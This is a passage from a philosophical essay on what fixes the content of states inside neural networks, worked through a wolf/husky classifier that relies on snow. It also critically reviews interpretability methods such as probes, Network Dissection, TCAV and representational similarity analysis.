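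A very large majority said that cognition involves representations. Yet when neuroscientists and psychologists were asked whether a particular response represented its stimulus, their average answer in the first account was "neither agree nor disagree". The answers clustered around the middle rather than splitting into two opposed camps. They preferred "responds to", "processes" and "carries information about", both in this account and in the next two.

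Favela and Machery conclude that the concept of representation is unclear and that scientists confuse representations with natural signs. Smoke is a natural sign of fire but, unlike a map of a city, it cannot misrepresent what it indicates. In a discussion hosted by Middlebrooks (2025), *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?*, the philosopher Rosa Cao objected that scientists may use the word confidently in ways that the survey didn't reach. The survey's short accounts leave room for that, since a scientist with strict standards might answer "neither agree nor disagree" because a few lines about one brain area are not enough to go on. But strict standards don't so easily explain why adding a wider network that used the response made no detectable difference, since philosophers commonly treat use as a requirement for representation.

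The survey weakens one argument for realism, that neuroscientists constantly cite representations and so must be committed to states that can be wrong about the world. Many of them seem to use the word for something closer to a reliable response, much as machine-learning researchers use it for an encoding that later stages can use. The survey does not settle whether explanations need content, because scientists could misdescribe their own best theories. Richmond (2023), in a commentary on *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, adds that a concept may have a legitimate role in science even if it does not divide brain activity neatly into representations and everything else. Cao worries about people confusing the two uses of the word. She would let neuroscientists keep it for states that have little to do with mental representation, provided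 that nobody treats an account of those states as an explanation of the mind.

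## What would fix the content of a state inside a classifier

Realists about content think that a network's states are about things regardless of how anyone interprets them, and that this helps to explain what the network does. Errors look like their best evidence, since a state can be wrong only if it is about something. But a realist who explains a wrong label by a wrong state needs an independent way to tell what the state is about. Otherwise, "the unit misrepresented the husky as a wolf" just repeats that the label was wrong. Egan denies that any natural relation fixes content, so she can let whoever gives the explanation choose it. Because realists think content doesn't depend on interpretation, they need a theory of content, an account of which facts make a state about one thing and not another.

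Williams and colleagues list facts that a theory of content might use when the state is a vector inside a network. These include the vector's relations to inputs from the environment, to the behaviour it leads to, to the training examples, and to other vehicles. Even in a very simple case, different relations can support assigning the vector different contents.

### A unit that fires on snow

Suppose someone trains a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 100 photographs of each. Snow is visible in 95 of the wolf photographs and 5 of the husky photographs. One unit has an activation of 1 when the picture contains snow and 0 when it doesn't, and the network outputs "wolf" for 1 and "husky" for 0. It labels 190 of the 200 photographs correctly. Its mistakes are five wolves on bare ground and five huskies on snow.

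For one of those five huskies, as for the shaded horse, the activations alone don't show where the error occurred. It was in the unit if the unit's content is "wolf", but in the later weights if the content is "snow". The table counts the unit's errors over all 200 photographs for several possible contents, assuming that an activation of 0 represents the content as absent and that only snow produces large white areas in these pictures.

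| Content of the unit | Errors when it fires | Errors when it is silent |
|---|---|---|
| A wolf | 5 huskies on snow | 5 wolves on bare ground |
| Snow | None | None |
| A large white area | None | None |
| A wolf anywhere, or a husky on snow | None | 5 wolves on bare ground |
| A wolf on snow, or a husky on snow | None | None |

The contents with an "or" in them illustrate what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem in 1987. If a state represents whatever causes it, then anything that seems to trigger it in error can be added to its content after an "or", and the error disappears. Landau and Keren give the example of a horse that, in poor light, triggers the brain state that dogs normally trigger. The causal facts alone don't determine whether that state represents "dog", "dog or horse", or "dog under ideal conditions". They also don't determine which link in the causal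 chain the state represents, because the light the animal reflects and the image on the viewer's retina also cause the state.

### Covariation

The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever it varies with most closely. Mutual information measures this as the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Before anyone looks at the unit, a photograph is equally likely to show a wolf or a husky, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Once the activation is known, there is still a 5% chance of guessing the animal wrongly, and the remaining uncertainty is

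−0.05 × log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 × log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29 bits.

So the unit carries roughly 0.71 bits of information about the animal. Snow is also present in exactly half of the photographs, and the activation always indicates whether it is present, so the unit carries the full 1 bit about snow.

By this measure the unit represents snow, and its response to the husky was correct. But applied further, the same rule implies that the unit represents pixel patterns rather than snow, because it responds to snow only through patterns of brightness and would respond to the same patterns in a picture of a white beach. If the unit represents the pixel pattern that activates it, it can hardly ever be wrong.

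Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, find the same weakness in the loosest way scientists use "representation", where a state represents anything it carries information about. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to edges would then represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a patch of texture, all at once. This usage also gives no basis for calling anything a misrepresentation. Someone wearing glasses that flip the world left to right will reach the wrong way for a cup, even though their visual states carry as much information about the cup's position as anyone else's. Baker and colleagues still think the usage suits much of machine learning, where researchers want to compare encodings without arguing about what the encodings are about.

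Several repairs rely only on causes and correlations. Fred Dretske once proposed that only correlations during learning should fix content, so that a state could be wrong later. The proposal doesn't help here, because the huskies on snow were in the training set. Removing them wouldn't help much either. The unit's firing in training would then have correlated equally well with wolves and snow, but the unit would still have fired at a husky on snow if it had been shown one.

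Fodor's own solution is to work out which causal link depends on the other. Wolves make the unit fire only because snow does. If snow stopped making it fire, wolves would stop too, but snow would still make it fire even if photographers photographed wolves only in summer. So the content is "snow". But snow makes the unit fire only because large white areas do, so the same reasoning moves the content back towards the pixels.

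*Readout Representation* (2025) defines what a neural state represents as the input that can be recovered from it, even if something else caused the state. This definition allows for error. If electrical noise set the unit to 1 while the classifier was processing a photograph of bare ground, the recovered picture would show snow that wasn't there. The picture recovered from the husky's activation would also show snow, but the husky photograph does contain snow, so the definition gives no reason to call that case a misrepresentation.

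### What the state is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Teleosemantic theories, which Landau and Keren trace mainly to Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske in the 1980s, use this notion of function to explain content. On these theories, a state varies with many things but represents the one that it has the function of carrying information about or helping the system respond to. In animals, evolution or learning gives a state its function. A state can be wrong because it can fail to perform that function.

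These theories disagree about what the wolf unit represents because some determine a state's content by what produces it and others by what uses it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe Karen Neander's view, on which a perceptual state represents the environmental features that it has the function of being reliably produced by. On this view a toad's state represents something small, dark and moving, not a fly, and by the same reasoning the wolf unit represents snow. Dretske's later theory also favours snow, because a system can recruit a state to indicate a condition only if the state already indicates it, and the unit always indicates snow but only usually indicates wolves.

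Millikan looks at the consumer, the part of the system that uses the state, and asks what had to be true for that use to succeed. In this network, the consumer is the set of final weights that leads to the label "wolf", and in training that use succeeded only when the photograph showed a wolf. So the content is "wolf", and the unit misrepresented the husky as a wolf.

In Nicholas Shea's theory, a state's content depends on which correlation directly explains how the system achieved the results that feedback stabilised. If the result is correct sorting, snow helped only because it usually came with wolves, so the correlation with wolves is the direct explanation and the content is again "wolf". The content could change in a larger network where later units combine this activation with others that respond to ear shape and eye colour. Snow would then be one piece of evidence among several in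 the best explanation of how the network sorts the animals, and the unit would represent snow. Landau and Keren conclude from Shea's emphasis on consumers that finding out what a model represents requires mechanistic work to establish which parts use which states.

This disagreement is a little different from the one about the frog that Egan relied on, because each theory gives the state a fairly definite content once the facts about training and later weights are fixed, whatever anyone's interests. But nothing about the classifier is a reason to choose one theory over the others. Geiger and colleagues suggest that a state's causal role, as a variable in a simplified causal model, sometimes captures its content well. Here a model with "wolf" in that role fits 190 of the 200 photographs and one with "snow" fits all of them so, as with the network that judges sameness, a realist needs a reason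 to prefer the less accurate model.

### Structural resemblance

A map represents a country by having a similar structure. Facchin, in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, sets out four conditions, due to Paweł Gładziejewski, for a vehicle to represent in this way:

- Its parts correspond one to one to parts of the target, and a relation among them mirrors a relation among the target's parts.
- The similarity guides what the system does about the target.
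- It can do so even when the vehicle is decoupled from the target, as when someone plans a route at home.
- The system can detect the errors that the vehicle leads to.

A theory that fixes content by resemblance has to work with a whole layer, because a unit that is either on or off has too little structure to resemble much. Each photograph corresponds to a point in the layer's activation space, and the distances between points might mirror relations among things in the world. Suppose that photographs of wolves lie closer to photographs of polar bears than to photographs of huskies. The layer then resembles an ordering of places more than a family tree of animals. The husky on snow lies among the wolves, which is an error if the layer maps animals but not if it maps places.

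Resemblance alone does not determine what a state represents. As Facchin points out, structure may determine only how a target is represented, while something else, such as a function, determines what the target is. Resemblance may also be too easy to find, because almost any two things match if they are divided into parts in a sufficiently unnatural way. An ordinary classifier has particular trouble meeting the last condition, because once training is over, nothing in it detects that "wolf" was the wrong label.

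Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, tested the idea that arrangement determines content on many small networks. In those that sorted faces, the relations among face categories varied from one network to another, and may have reflected artificial relations instead of similarities that people would recognise. Networks that sorted colours developed more consistent arrangements, which matched the structure of human colour judgements. Townsend takes the colour results as support for structural theories, but the face results pose a difficulty for them. If arrangement determines content, networks doing the same job can represent the same faces differently, so the contents can't explain their shared success.

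### History and social setting

Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms, because the word "elm" comes from a community whose use of it goes back to elms. Externalism is the view that what words and thoughts are about depends partly on such facts outside the person. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever apply it to AI systems, after removing assumptions that hold only for human speakers. In one of their examples, a program rejects a woman's mortgage application. On their approach, the meaning of the program's output depends on the program's history and on the practices of the people around it, and nobody has to understand the computation to establish that meaning.

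For the wolf classifier, this approach works best at the output. As in the zebra network, people's use of the word determines what the label means, so the label "wolf" on a photo of a husky is false even though the network was responding to snow.

The unit's content is harder to determine. The unit was trained on labels that refer to wolves, which favours the content "wolf", but nobody attached a word to it and no community uses it to communicate. If an engineer later names it the snow unit, an externalist has to decide whether the name affects its content. The meaning of the output makes the label false, but to explain why the network printed that label for this husky, one has to mention the snow.

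### Do these theories apply to trained models?

Most theories of content were made for animals and people. Dimitri Coelho Mollo discussed three ways of extending them in *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology.

1. The best existing theories apply as they stand. Coelho Mollo thinks this unlikely, because they require direct causal contact with the world and a history of selection, usually natural selection. Most current models are software without bodies, trained on texts and photographs that people produced.
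2. They apply with changes. A revised theory would have to show that contact through human-made data is enough, and that training is a suitable kind of selection. Coelho Mollo finds this plausible but doesn't think anyone has yet made clear what the changes are or whether they work.
3. AI systems need a substantially different theory. If the new theory also relies on information and selection, it may turn out to be a revised version of the old ones. If it doesn't, researchers lose part of their reason for studying networks with methods borrowed from cognitive science.

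*Alien Contents and Alien Metasemantics* explores the last possibility by considering whether AI systems might have contents that no human has, fixed in ways that human contents are not, and how people could recognise them as contents. In the wolf case, the content "a wolf anywhere, or a husky on snow" looks contrived to us, but that may not be a good reason to rule it out for a network.

### Whether training gives a state a function

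Revising the existing theories depends first on whether gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, can play the role of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein think it can, at least for language models. On their account, the pressure to reduce the loss, a measure of the model's error, shapes weights much as natural selection shapes traits, and the function of a configuration of weights is its role in reducing the loss. Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière had also defended an approach based on training history in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, but the 2026 abstract leaves open whether training is genuine learning.

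The arithmetic shows what gradient descent responds to. Let a be the unit's activation, p the probability that the network gives to "wolf", and y the number 1 if the label is "wolf" and 0 if it is "husky". With the usual loss for classifiers, each photograph changes the weight from the unit to the "wolf" score in proportion to

(y − p) × a.

Photographs without snow don't affect the weight, because a is 0. If the network starts undecided, with p at 0.5, the 95 photographs of wolves on snow each push the weight up by 0.5 and the 5 of huskies on snow each push it down by 0.5, for a net upward push of 45. So the weight grew because the unit's activation correlated with the label "wolf". That is close to what Dretske and Shea require, since the correlation explains why the system came to use the state. The process is less like natural selection, because there is no population of rival networks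 that reproduce at different rates.

A theory based on history also has odd consequences for duplicates. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing a molecule-for-molecule copy of a man, with none of the man's past. Landau and Keren report Shea's answer, that the copy would have no settled contents at first but would acquire them by interacting with its surroundings and learning from feedback. Suppose somebody fills a file with random numbers that happen to equal the wolf classifier's weights. If nobody trains this network further, it gets no feedback and never acquires contents. It labels the husky "wolf" through the same arithmetic as the trained network, yet only the trained network can have misrepresented anything. Content of this kind can help explain why a network came to have useful weights, but it doesn't seem to help explain why the network printed this label.

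### What counts as success

Even if training gives the unit a function, a realist still has to specify what counted as success. The formula measures success only against the label y. If an annotator had labelled one of the huskies on snow "wolf", training would have treated "wolf" as the right answer for that photograph. Wolves affected the weights because annotators usually labelled them correctly, so the realist has to explain why the function concerns the animals rather than the labels that linked them to the weights.

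The loss sets another standard. The pushes on the weight balance when 95 × (1 − p) = 5 × p, which gives p = 0.95. A network that could tell only whether there was snow would minimise the loss by giving every snowy photograph, including the one of the husky, a 95% probability of "wolf". That number is correct as an estimate from snow alone. The network's answer for the husky is a mistake when judged by the label or the animal, but it is the best answer the network could give when judged by the loss over the whole training set.

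Iwan Williams (2026), in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, avoids choosing between them by dropping the appeal to training history. A system has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it to do something. A chatbot deployed to answer factual questions has that function, even if its training task was to predict the next word. A component's function is whatever it does that contributes to the system's function. Williams argues that this account suits researchers who want to know why a model fails at the task people now use it for. On this account, the randomly generated duplicate also has a function as soon as someone uses it to sort wolves from huskies.

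One objection is that engineers can't intend anything for components they don't understand. Williams answers with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but forming them was still the minerals' function, because that was how the minerals contributed to the purpose the Romans intended.

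The comparison seems to count against the content "wolf". The minerals' function was to form plates, and the concrete's function was to last in seawater. By analogy, the network's function is to sort wolves from huskies, and the unit contributes by responding to snow. The unit responded correctly to the snow around the husky, so the network failed to perform its function without this unit misrepresenting anything. Deployment functions still allow for other errors, such as a unit not responding to a snowfield.

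### The world or only photographs

Coelho Mollo raises a further worry about any revised theory. If a model has received only people's pictures and descriptions, its states might represent only how certain human populations represent the world. The worry seems stronger for text than for photographs. A wolf causes a pattern of light on a camera's sensor whatever the photographer believes about it, and someone who has seen wolves only in photographs can still think about wolves.

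But people decide which photographs exist and which ones enter a training set. 95 of the 100 wolves may have stood on snow because of where photographers go and what editors like, and the pattern needn't hold for wolves in general. The correlation that explains why the network has the unit would then be a fact about a collection of pictures. On a theory that fixes content by what explains success in training, this makes "the kind of photograph that people label 'wolf'" a serious alternative to "wolf". The difference matters when someone photographs a wolf in July and the unit stays silent. The unit is wrong if its content is "wolf", but it may be right if its content is that typical sort of photograph.

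### Whether a detector does more than a switch

A theory of content can say what a representation is about without showing that a given state is a representation. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes this point about teleosemantics, which explains the content of states inside a system that already uses them to guide its behaviour. In 2007 the philosopher William Ramsey set out what else is needed in his "job description challenge", which is to explain what a state does in a system, beyond responding to one thing and causing another, that makes it work as a representation.

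Pulling a gun's trigger reliably moves the firing pin, which fires the cartridge, but nobody thinks the pin represents the trigger. Ramsey argues that many supposed detectors in brains and networks are likewise only reliable causal switches. A map does more, because its user relies on the match between its layout and the land. The wolf unit looks like a switch, since snow turns it on and it raises the score for "wolf". A gun also uses its firing pin, so the network's use of the unit isn't enough to make the unit a representation.

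A follower of Dretske's theory could reply that the unit has its place because of the information it carries, as the formula for the weight shows. Ramsey can accept this and point out that it explains only how the unit got there. A gunsmith also chooses a firing pin because it moves reliably with the trigger, but the pin does not represent the trigger's movement.

Other defenders of detectors deny that detectors differ so much from maps. If a unit's activation rises with the amount of snow in an image, ranking images by activation also ranks them by snow cover, and later layers can use that ranking. However, a firing pin that struck harder when someone pulled the trigger harder would have the same kind of structure, so on this view even very simple mechanisms would count as representing something.

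A more promising reply appeals to cases where many later computations use one state. In a classifier with 1,000 labels, a snow unit might raise the scores for "wolf" and "snowplough", lower the score for "camel", and raise the score for "ski" only when another unit responds to a person. The unit would then make one fact about the scene available for several purposes, and in combination with other facts, which is more than a firing pin does. Ramsey could still call it a switch connected to many outputs. Experiments on circuits are needed to find out whether real units work this way. If they do, the content that fits the unit's role is "snow", and on that reading the unit correctly represented the husky image as containing snow.

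## What decoding and similarity studies show

In the wolf classifier example, we were told that the unit was active for snow. Researchers who study a real network have no such description to start from, so they look for correlations between activations and pictures. Decoding studies test which properties of a picture can be recovered from the activations. Similarity studies compare two systems, such as two networks or a network and a brain, by checking whether both treat the same pictures as alike. Researchers often conclude from both kinds of study that a unit or a layer represents something, but critics argue that the correlations don't support this claim.

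### Labelling units by image region

David Bau and colleagues introduced Network Dissection in 2017. It uses photographs in which people have outlined things such as wheels, grass and aeroplanes. A program runs a trained classifier on them and examines one channel at a time, a channel being all the units that share a filter. It marks the area A where the channel is most active and compares it with the area C that people outlined for a concept. The score is the "intersection over union",

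IoU = |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|,

which is the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in at least one. If the channel is most active on 200 pixels, the aeroplane covers 300, and 100 pixels are in both areas, the score is 100/400, or 0.25.

Bau and colleagues matched a channel to a concept if their overlap score was above 0.04. Two areas of equal size reach that score when they share only about 8% of their pixels. Timo Freiesleben reviews the study in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* and finds the threshold surprisingly low and the results unimpressive. Even the best examples scored only about 0.3. In a ResNet, the network type Bau and colleagues considered most interpretable, only a small fraction of channels passed the threshold, and only about a quarter of the concepts matched any channel. Up to 37 channels matched "aeroplane".

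The matches were not accidental, however, because agreement with human concepts fell when Bau and colleagues rotated the channels, replacing each with a mixture of several. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, points out that the aeroplane channels emerged in a network trained to label scenes, such as airfields and hangars, rather than objects.

Freiesleben thinks a part of a network represents a concept only if it is active for instances of the concept and removing or altering it disrupts the concept's role in the network's predictions. Network Dissection tests only the first condition. In a follow-up study, removing units reduced accuracy on particular classes by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case.

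Classifiers don't seem to need units that respond selectively, either. Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos added a term to the training loss that discouraged units from responding to some classes more than others, and found that this could improve performance, while encouraging selectivity made it worse. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some that people don't use, but that there is little evidence they store human concepts in single units. The sparse autoencoders described earlier avoid part of this criticism by looking for combinations of units, but the labels given to those combinations still rest on correlations.

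### What a set of pictures leaves open

Even a perfect match between a unit and a set of pictures would leave it uncertain what the unit represents. Räz distinguishes a concept's extension, the things it applies to, from its meaning, which includes its relations to other concepts. The meaning of "cat", for example, includes that cats are animals and usually have fur. People identify a network's concepts from examples, which give only part of each concept's extension. When an observer sees a plane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Network Dissection is further limited to a fixed list of concepts, so its best match may still be wrong.

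An experimenter can reduce this uncertainty by making pictures that separate the candidates, such as shiny tubes without wings. Räz recommends using synthetic pictures for this purpose and combining several methods, and is more optimistic than Freiesleben that networks learn real relations between concepts. Avoiding representational vocabulary doesn't remove the uncertainty, because someone who says only that the unit responds to aeroplanes also has to rule out shiny tubes. The disjunction problem becomes a separate difficulty for content only once the experiments are complete.

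Feature visualisation avoids collecting examples by constructing a picture that strongly activates a unit. A program starts from random pixels and repeatedly changes the picture x by

x ← x + η × ∂a/∂x,

where a is the unit's activation and η sets the size of each step. For the first unit of the zebra network, once a patch activates it at all, the derivative is just the filter's weights. Each step therefore darkens the left column, brightens the right one and leaves the middle alone, and the result is a picture of the edge that the unit responds to.

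Deeper units are harder to interpret. Without extra constraints, the program often produces patterns that mean nothing to people, and the constraints that make the pictures look natural can introduce artefacts. Freiesleben discusses a unit for which Chris Olah and colleagues obtained images of cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies, depending on the starting pixels and the objective. They called the unit "polysemantic", meaning it responds to several unrelated things.

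Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, showed that even clear visualisations can mislead. They built networks whose visualisations showed arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the networks processed natural pictures. They also found that ordinary networks process visualisations very differently from natural pictures. A visualisation may therefore correctly show something that strongly activates a unit and still be a poor guide to what the unit does when the network classifies a photograph.

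### Probes

Researchers train a probe while leaving the network's own weights alone. A linear probe computes

p = softmax(Wh + b),

where h is the list of activations, W and b contain the probe's own weights and biases, and p gives a probability for each label. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio popularised the method in 2016. They trained probes on successive layers of image classifiers to predict the picture's class, and found that the probes generally became more accurate towards the end of the network.

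Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, explains what a successful probe shows. Let Z be the property, such as whether the animal is a wolf. The mutual information between Z and the activations is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the initial uncertainty about the property and H(Z | h) is what remains of it given the activations. A probe's expected loss, measured in bits, cannot be lower than the remaining uncertainty. So H(Z) minus that loss is a lower limit on the information.

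Suppose a probe assigns "wolf" a probability of 95% when the snow unit is active and 5% when it is inactive. Its average loss is about 0.29 bits, so it recovers all of the 0.71 bits that the unit carries about the animal. A probe that uses 80% and 20% instead has a loss of about 0.42 bits and recovers only 0.58. A probe can therefore perform poorly because it was badly chosen, even when the information is present.

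A good probe result can also show less than it seems to. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that, under a mild assumption, the vectors a language model computes for a sentence contain the same amount of information about its linguistic properties as the sentence itself. The argument relies on the data-processing inequality, by which computation cannot add information about a property beyond what the input contains. For the same reason, no layer of an image classifier contains more information about wolves than the pixels do, so if information were enough for representation, the raw photograph would already represent a wolf.

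But the layers can make the information easier to use. Recognising a wolf from pixels takes a large network, while a weighted sum of a late layer's activations may be enough. Harding therefore wants probes to resemble the part of the network that comes after the activations, and suggests preferring small and often linear probes. Linear probes make sense at the last hidden layer, where the rest of the classifier is itself a weighted sum followed by softmax. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* rejects artificial limits on probes and recommends using the best one available. That is the right choice for measuring how much information the activations contain, but it is less suitable for finding out what the network could extract.

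Even information that is easy to extract may go unused. Suppose the wolf network has another unit that is active for photographs taken at dusk, but its weights to both labels are zero. A linear probe would decode dusk perfectly, even though the unit has no effect on any label.

### Concept vectors

Been Kim and colleagues introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) in 2018. It begins with a set of pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures that serve as counterexamples. A linear classifier learns to separate their activations in one layer. The direction at right angles to the boundary between the two sets, pointing towards the examples, is the concept vector v. The next step measures how a label's score s changes as the activations h move along v:

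S = ∇s(h) · v.

In the zebra network, the "zebra" score has weights of 0.1 and 0.2. If the concept vector for stripes were (0.8, 0.6), S would be 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20, so one step along the vector would raise the "zebra" score by 0.20. In earlier layers of larger networks, S differs from picture to picture. The TCAV score is the share of a class's pictures for which S is positive. If S were positive for 80 out of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score would be 0.8.

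According to Freiesleben, Kim and colleagues found that one classifier relied on colours such as red to recognise fire engines, and that another associated aprons with women. These results go beyond decoding because the score S measures how sensitive the output is to a direction in activation space. But the direction may not correspond to the intended concept. If the basketballs are the only orange objects in the example pictures, the vector for "basketball" may be a vector for "orange". The method also can't discover concepts that people lack, since someone has to supply the examples.

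### Harding's three tests

Harding developed the tests of information, use and misrepresentation for language models, but researchers can also apply them to activations in image classifiers. A successful probe shows only that the activations pass the test of information.

The test of use requires an intervention that makes information about the property harder to extract and leaves the activations otherwise unchanged. If g is a probe and a is the intervention, then

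H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

must hold for every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for the later layers. This means that the intervention makes all these probes less certain. For example, a probe that went from 95% "wolf" to 50% would go from 0.29 bits of uncertainty to 1 bit. If the network then does worse at its task, it was using the information. The dusk unit would fail this test, because changing its activation has no effect on the output.

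Removing information about one property while leaving everything else unchanged can be difficult. The snow unit has a single activation, which carries information about both snow and wolves. Setting it to 0.5 would hide both properties, so the experiment would show that the network uses the unit but not which property the unit represents.

For the third test, Harding counts a representation as incorrect if it makes later layers process an input as though it had a property it lacks. In one of Harding's examples, a language model wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, possibly because it processed "waltzes" as a verb. The snow unit misrepresents the husky on snow if the property under test is "wolf", but not if it is "snow". The tests can therefore evaluate a proposed content, but they don't show which of these two the unit represents.

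This is partly deliberate, because Harding wants tests that supporters of different theories of content can all use, and specifies the task in advance instead of asking what ultimately connects a model to the world. *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats this dependence on a task as unsuitable for a general account of representation. It also drops the test of misrepresentation, on the grounds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. Dropping the test removes a demanding requirement, but also the feature that most clearly separates a content-based description from a causal one.

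Harding thinks explanations like the one about "waltzes" assume that models represent properties, because no comparably clear non-representational explanations exist for such complex tasks. This suggests that the vocabulary is needed in practice, though Harding allows that representational explanations of these models might all be false.

### Whether content belongs to units at all

In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) accepts that a trained network represents something but doubts that its units do. Duede uses "represent" as philosophers of science do, to mean that a model stands in for a target, the way a scale model stands in for a bridge. A network represents in this sense because people interpret its inputs and outputs as states of the target.

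The units between a network's input and output need not represent parts of the target. In a simple linear regression, almost every variable has a meaning, such as height or weight. Duede thinks we should treat deep networks more like lattice gas models, which physicists have used to study how fluids flow. In these models, time moves in discrete steps and everything happens on a two-dimensional grid, so many details correspond to nothing in a real fluid, though the large-scale patterns are still useful.

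One argument against this comparison is that each layer of a network transforms the one before it, so simple contents might combine into complex ones. Duede replies that this assumes the early layers have contents, and that at most each layer represents the previous layer, much as a photograph of a painting of an orchard represents the painting and not the orchard. Another argument is that contents are spread across many units. Duede answers that if every unit contributes to every content, there is no reason to expect any one unit to have its own specific content.

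These replies are stronger for late layers than for early ones. As Freiesleben notes, some early units closely match edge detectors that engineers designed by hand, which is evidence for giving those units a specific interpretation. And if contents are spread across units, a combination of units could still have a specific interpretation. Duede's argument mainly shows that researchers need evidence for each such interpretation and can't infer it from the success of the whole network.

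### Comparing systems by their similarity matrices

Two networks with different numbers of units can't be compared unit by unit. Representational similarity analysis, which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in neuroscience in 2008, instead compares the relations among their responses. Researchers show each system the same pictures and record a list of activations for each one. For every pair of pictures i and j, they calculate a dissimilarity, often

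d(i, j) = 1 − corr(h(i), h(j)),

where corr is the correlation between the two lists. The results form a matrix for each system, and the researchers then correlate the two matrices.

Suppose that in a network the dissimilarity is 0.2 between a wolf and a polar bear, 0.8 between the wolf and a husky, and 0.9 between the polar bear and the husky. In a brain area, the same pairs give 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8. Both systems rank the pairs in the same order, so the rank correlation between their dissimilarity matrices is 1, even though no unit has been matched to any neuron. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports rank correlations for real vision models of about 0.95 within the same family and about 0.82 between two from different families, DINOv2 and DINOv3.

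The result depends on how researchers measure dissimilarity. For example, three lists of activations might be P = (1, 2, 3), Q = (2, 4, 6) and R = (3, 2, 1). Correlation ignores the overall strength of the response, so by that measure P and Q are identical, with a dissimilarity of 0, while P and R are as different as possible, with a dissimilarity of 2. Straight-line distance includes overall strength, and by that measure P is closer to R (about 2.8) than to Q (about 3.7).

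Grujičić (2024) argues in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* that the choice of similarity measure can change a study's conclusion. In one study, researchers showed people faces turned to five angles and recorded activity in a face-selective area of the brain. They wanted to know whether neurons there preferred a single view or responded alike to mirror-image views, such as 45° to the left and 45° to the right. The results favoured a single preferred view when similarity was measured by correlation, but fitted both hypotheses when it was measured by straight-line distance.

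Correlation and straight-line distance make different assumptions about which features of a response carry the representation. Correlation ignores the response's overall strength, so it leaves out something important if later stages of the brain or network use that strength, while straight-line distance includes it even if later stages ignore it. Grujičić complains that researchers rarely check whether later stages use it, so a good match doesn't establish that a network and a brain share a mechanism. One suggested check is whether networks that look similar by a given measure also make similar errors.

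Two systems can also have similar matrices even if their contents differ. Objects with similar shapes often have similar textures, so a system that responds to shape and one that responds to texture can produce nearly the same matrix. Grujičić points to networks of types known to rely heavily on texture. Their matrices still resembled those of a human brain area about as closely as other networks' matrices did.

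*Representation Biases* (Andrew Lampinen and colleagues, 2025) identifies another source of error. A network can compute a simple and a complicated feature equally well, yet the simple one may account for much more of the variation in its activations. The presence of snow could be a simple feature, and the presence of exactly one of two particular objects a more complicated one. Similarity analysis and other common methods mostly pick up the simple feature, so they can make two systems look alike even if the systems differ in the complicated one. The paper's extreme case is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The computation depends on information that standard analyses of the computer's states would miss. So failing to decode a property doesn't show that a system makes no use of it.

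### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious claim based on similarity studies. It proposes that, as networks improve, their activations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from pictures or text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. The paper treats pictures and sentences as shadows of the same world.

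To test the idea, Huh and colleagues compared neighbourhoods. For each item i in a collection, they found its k nearest neighbours according to each of two models, A and B. The alignment score is the average, over all items, of

|N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

where N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the two sets of neighbours. A score of 1 means that the models always choose the same neighbours. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar neighbourhoods. To compare vision with language, they used pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, giving the pictures to one model and the captions to the other. Language models that predicted text better also tended to align better with vision models.

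The highest score across vision and language was 0.16. With k set to 10, the two models therefore shared between one and two of each item's ten neighbours on average. Chance would give about 0.01 with the 1,024 pairs that Huh and colleagues used. They left open whether 0.16 reflected major differences or strong alignment with some noise.

They also offered a mathematical argument for convergence. Some models learn by telling apart observations that occur close together in time from ones that don't. In an idealised version, the dot product of two observations' vectors approaches

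log [P(x | y) / P(x)],

plus a constant, where P(x) is how often x occurs and P(x | y) is how often it occurs near y. If every event in the world produced exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events shared either, pictures and sentences would have the same pattern of co-occurrence. Models of both kinds would then learn the same similarities. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is unrealistic, since a picture can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

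This argument explains convergence by the training objective and by which events occur together, without needing to specify what any vector is about. So even if the hypothesis is true, the convergence may have an explanation that leaves content out.

### Recalibrating the evidence

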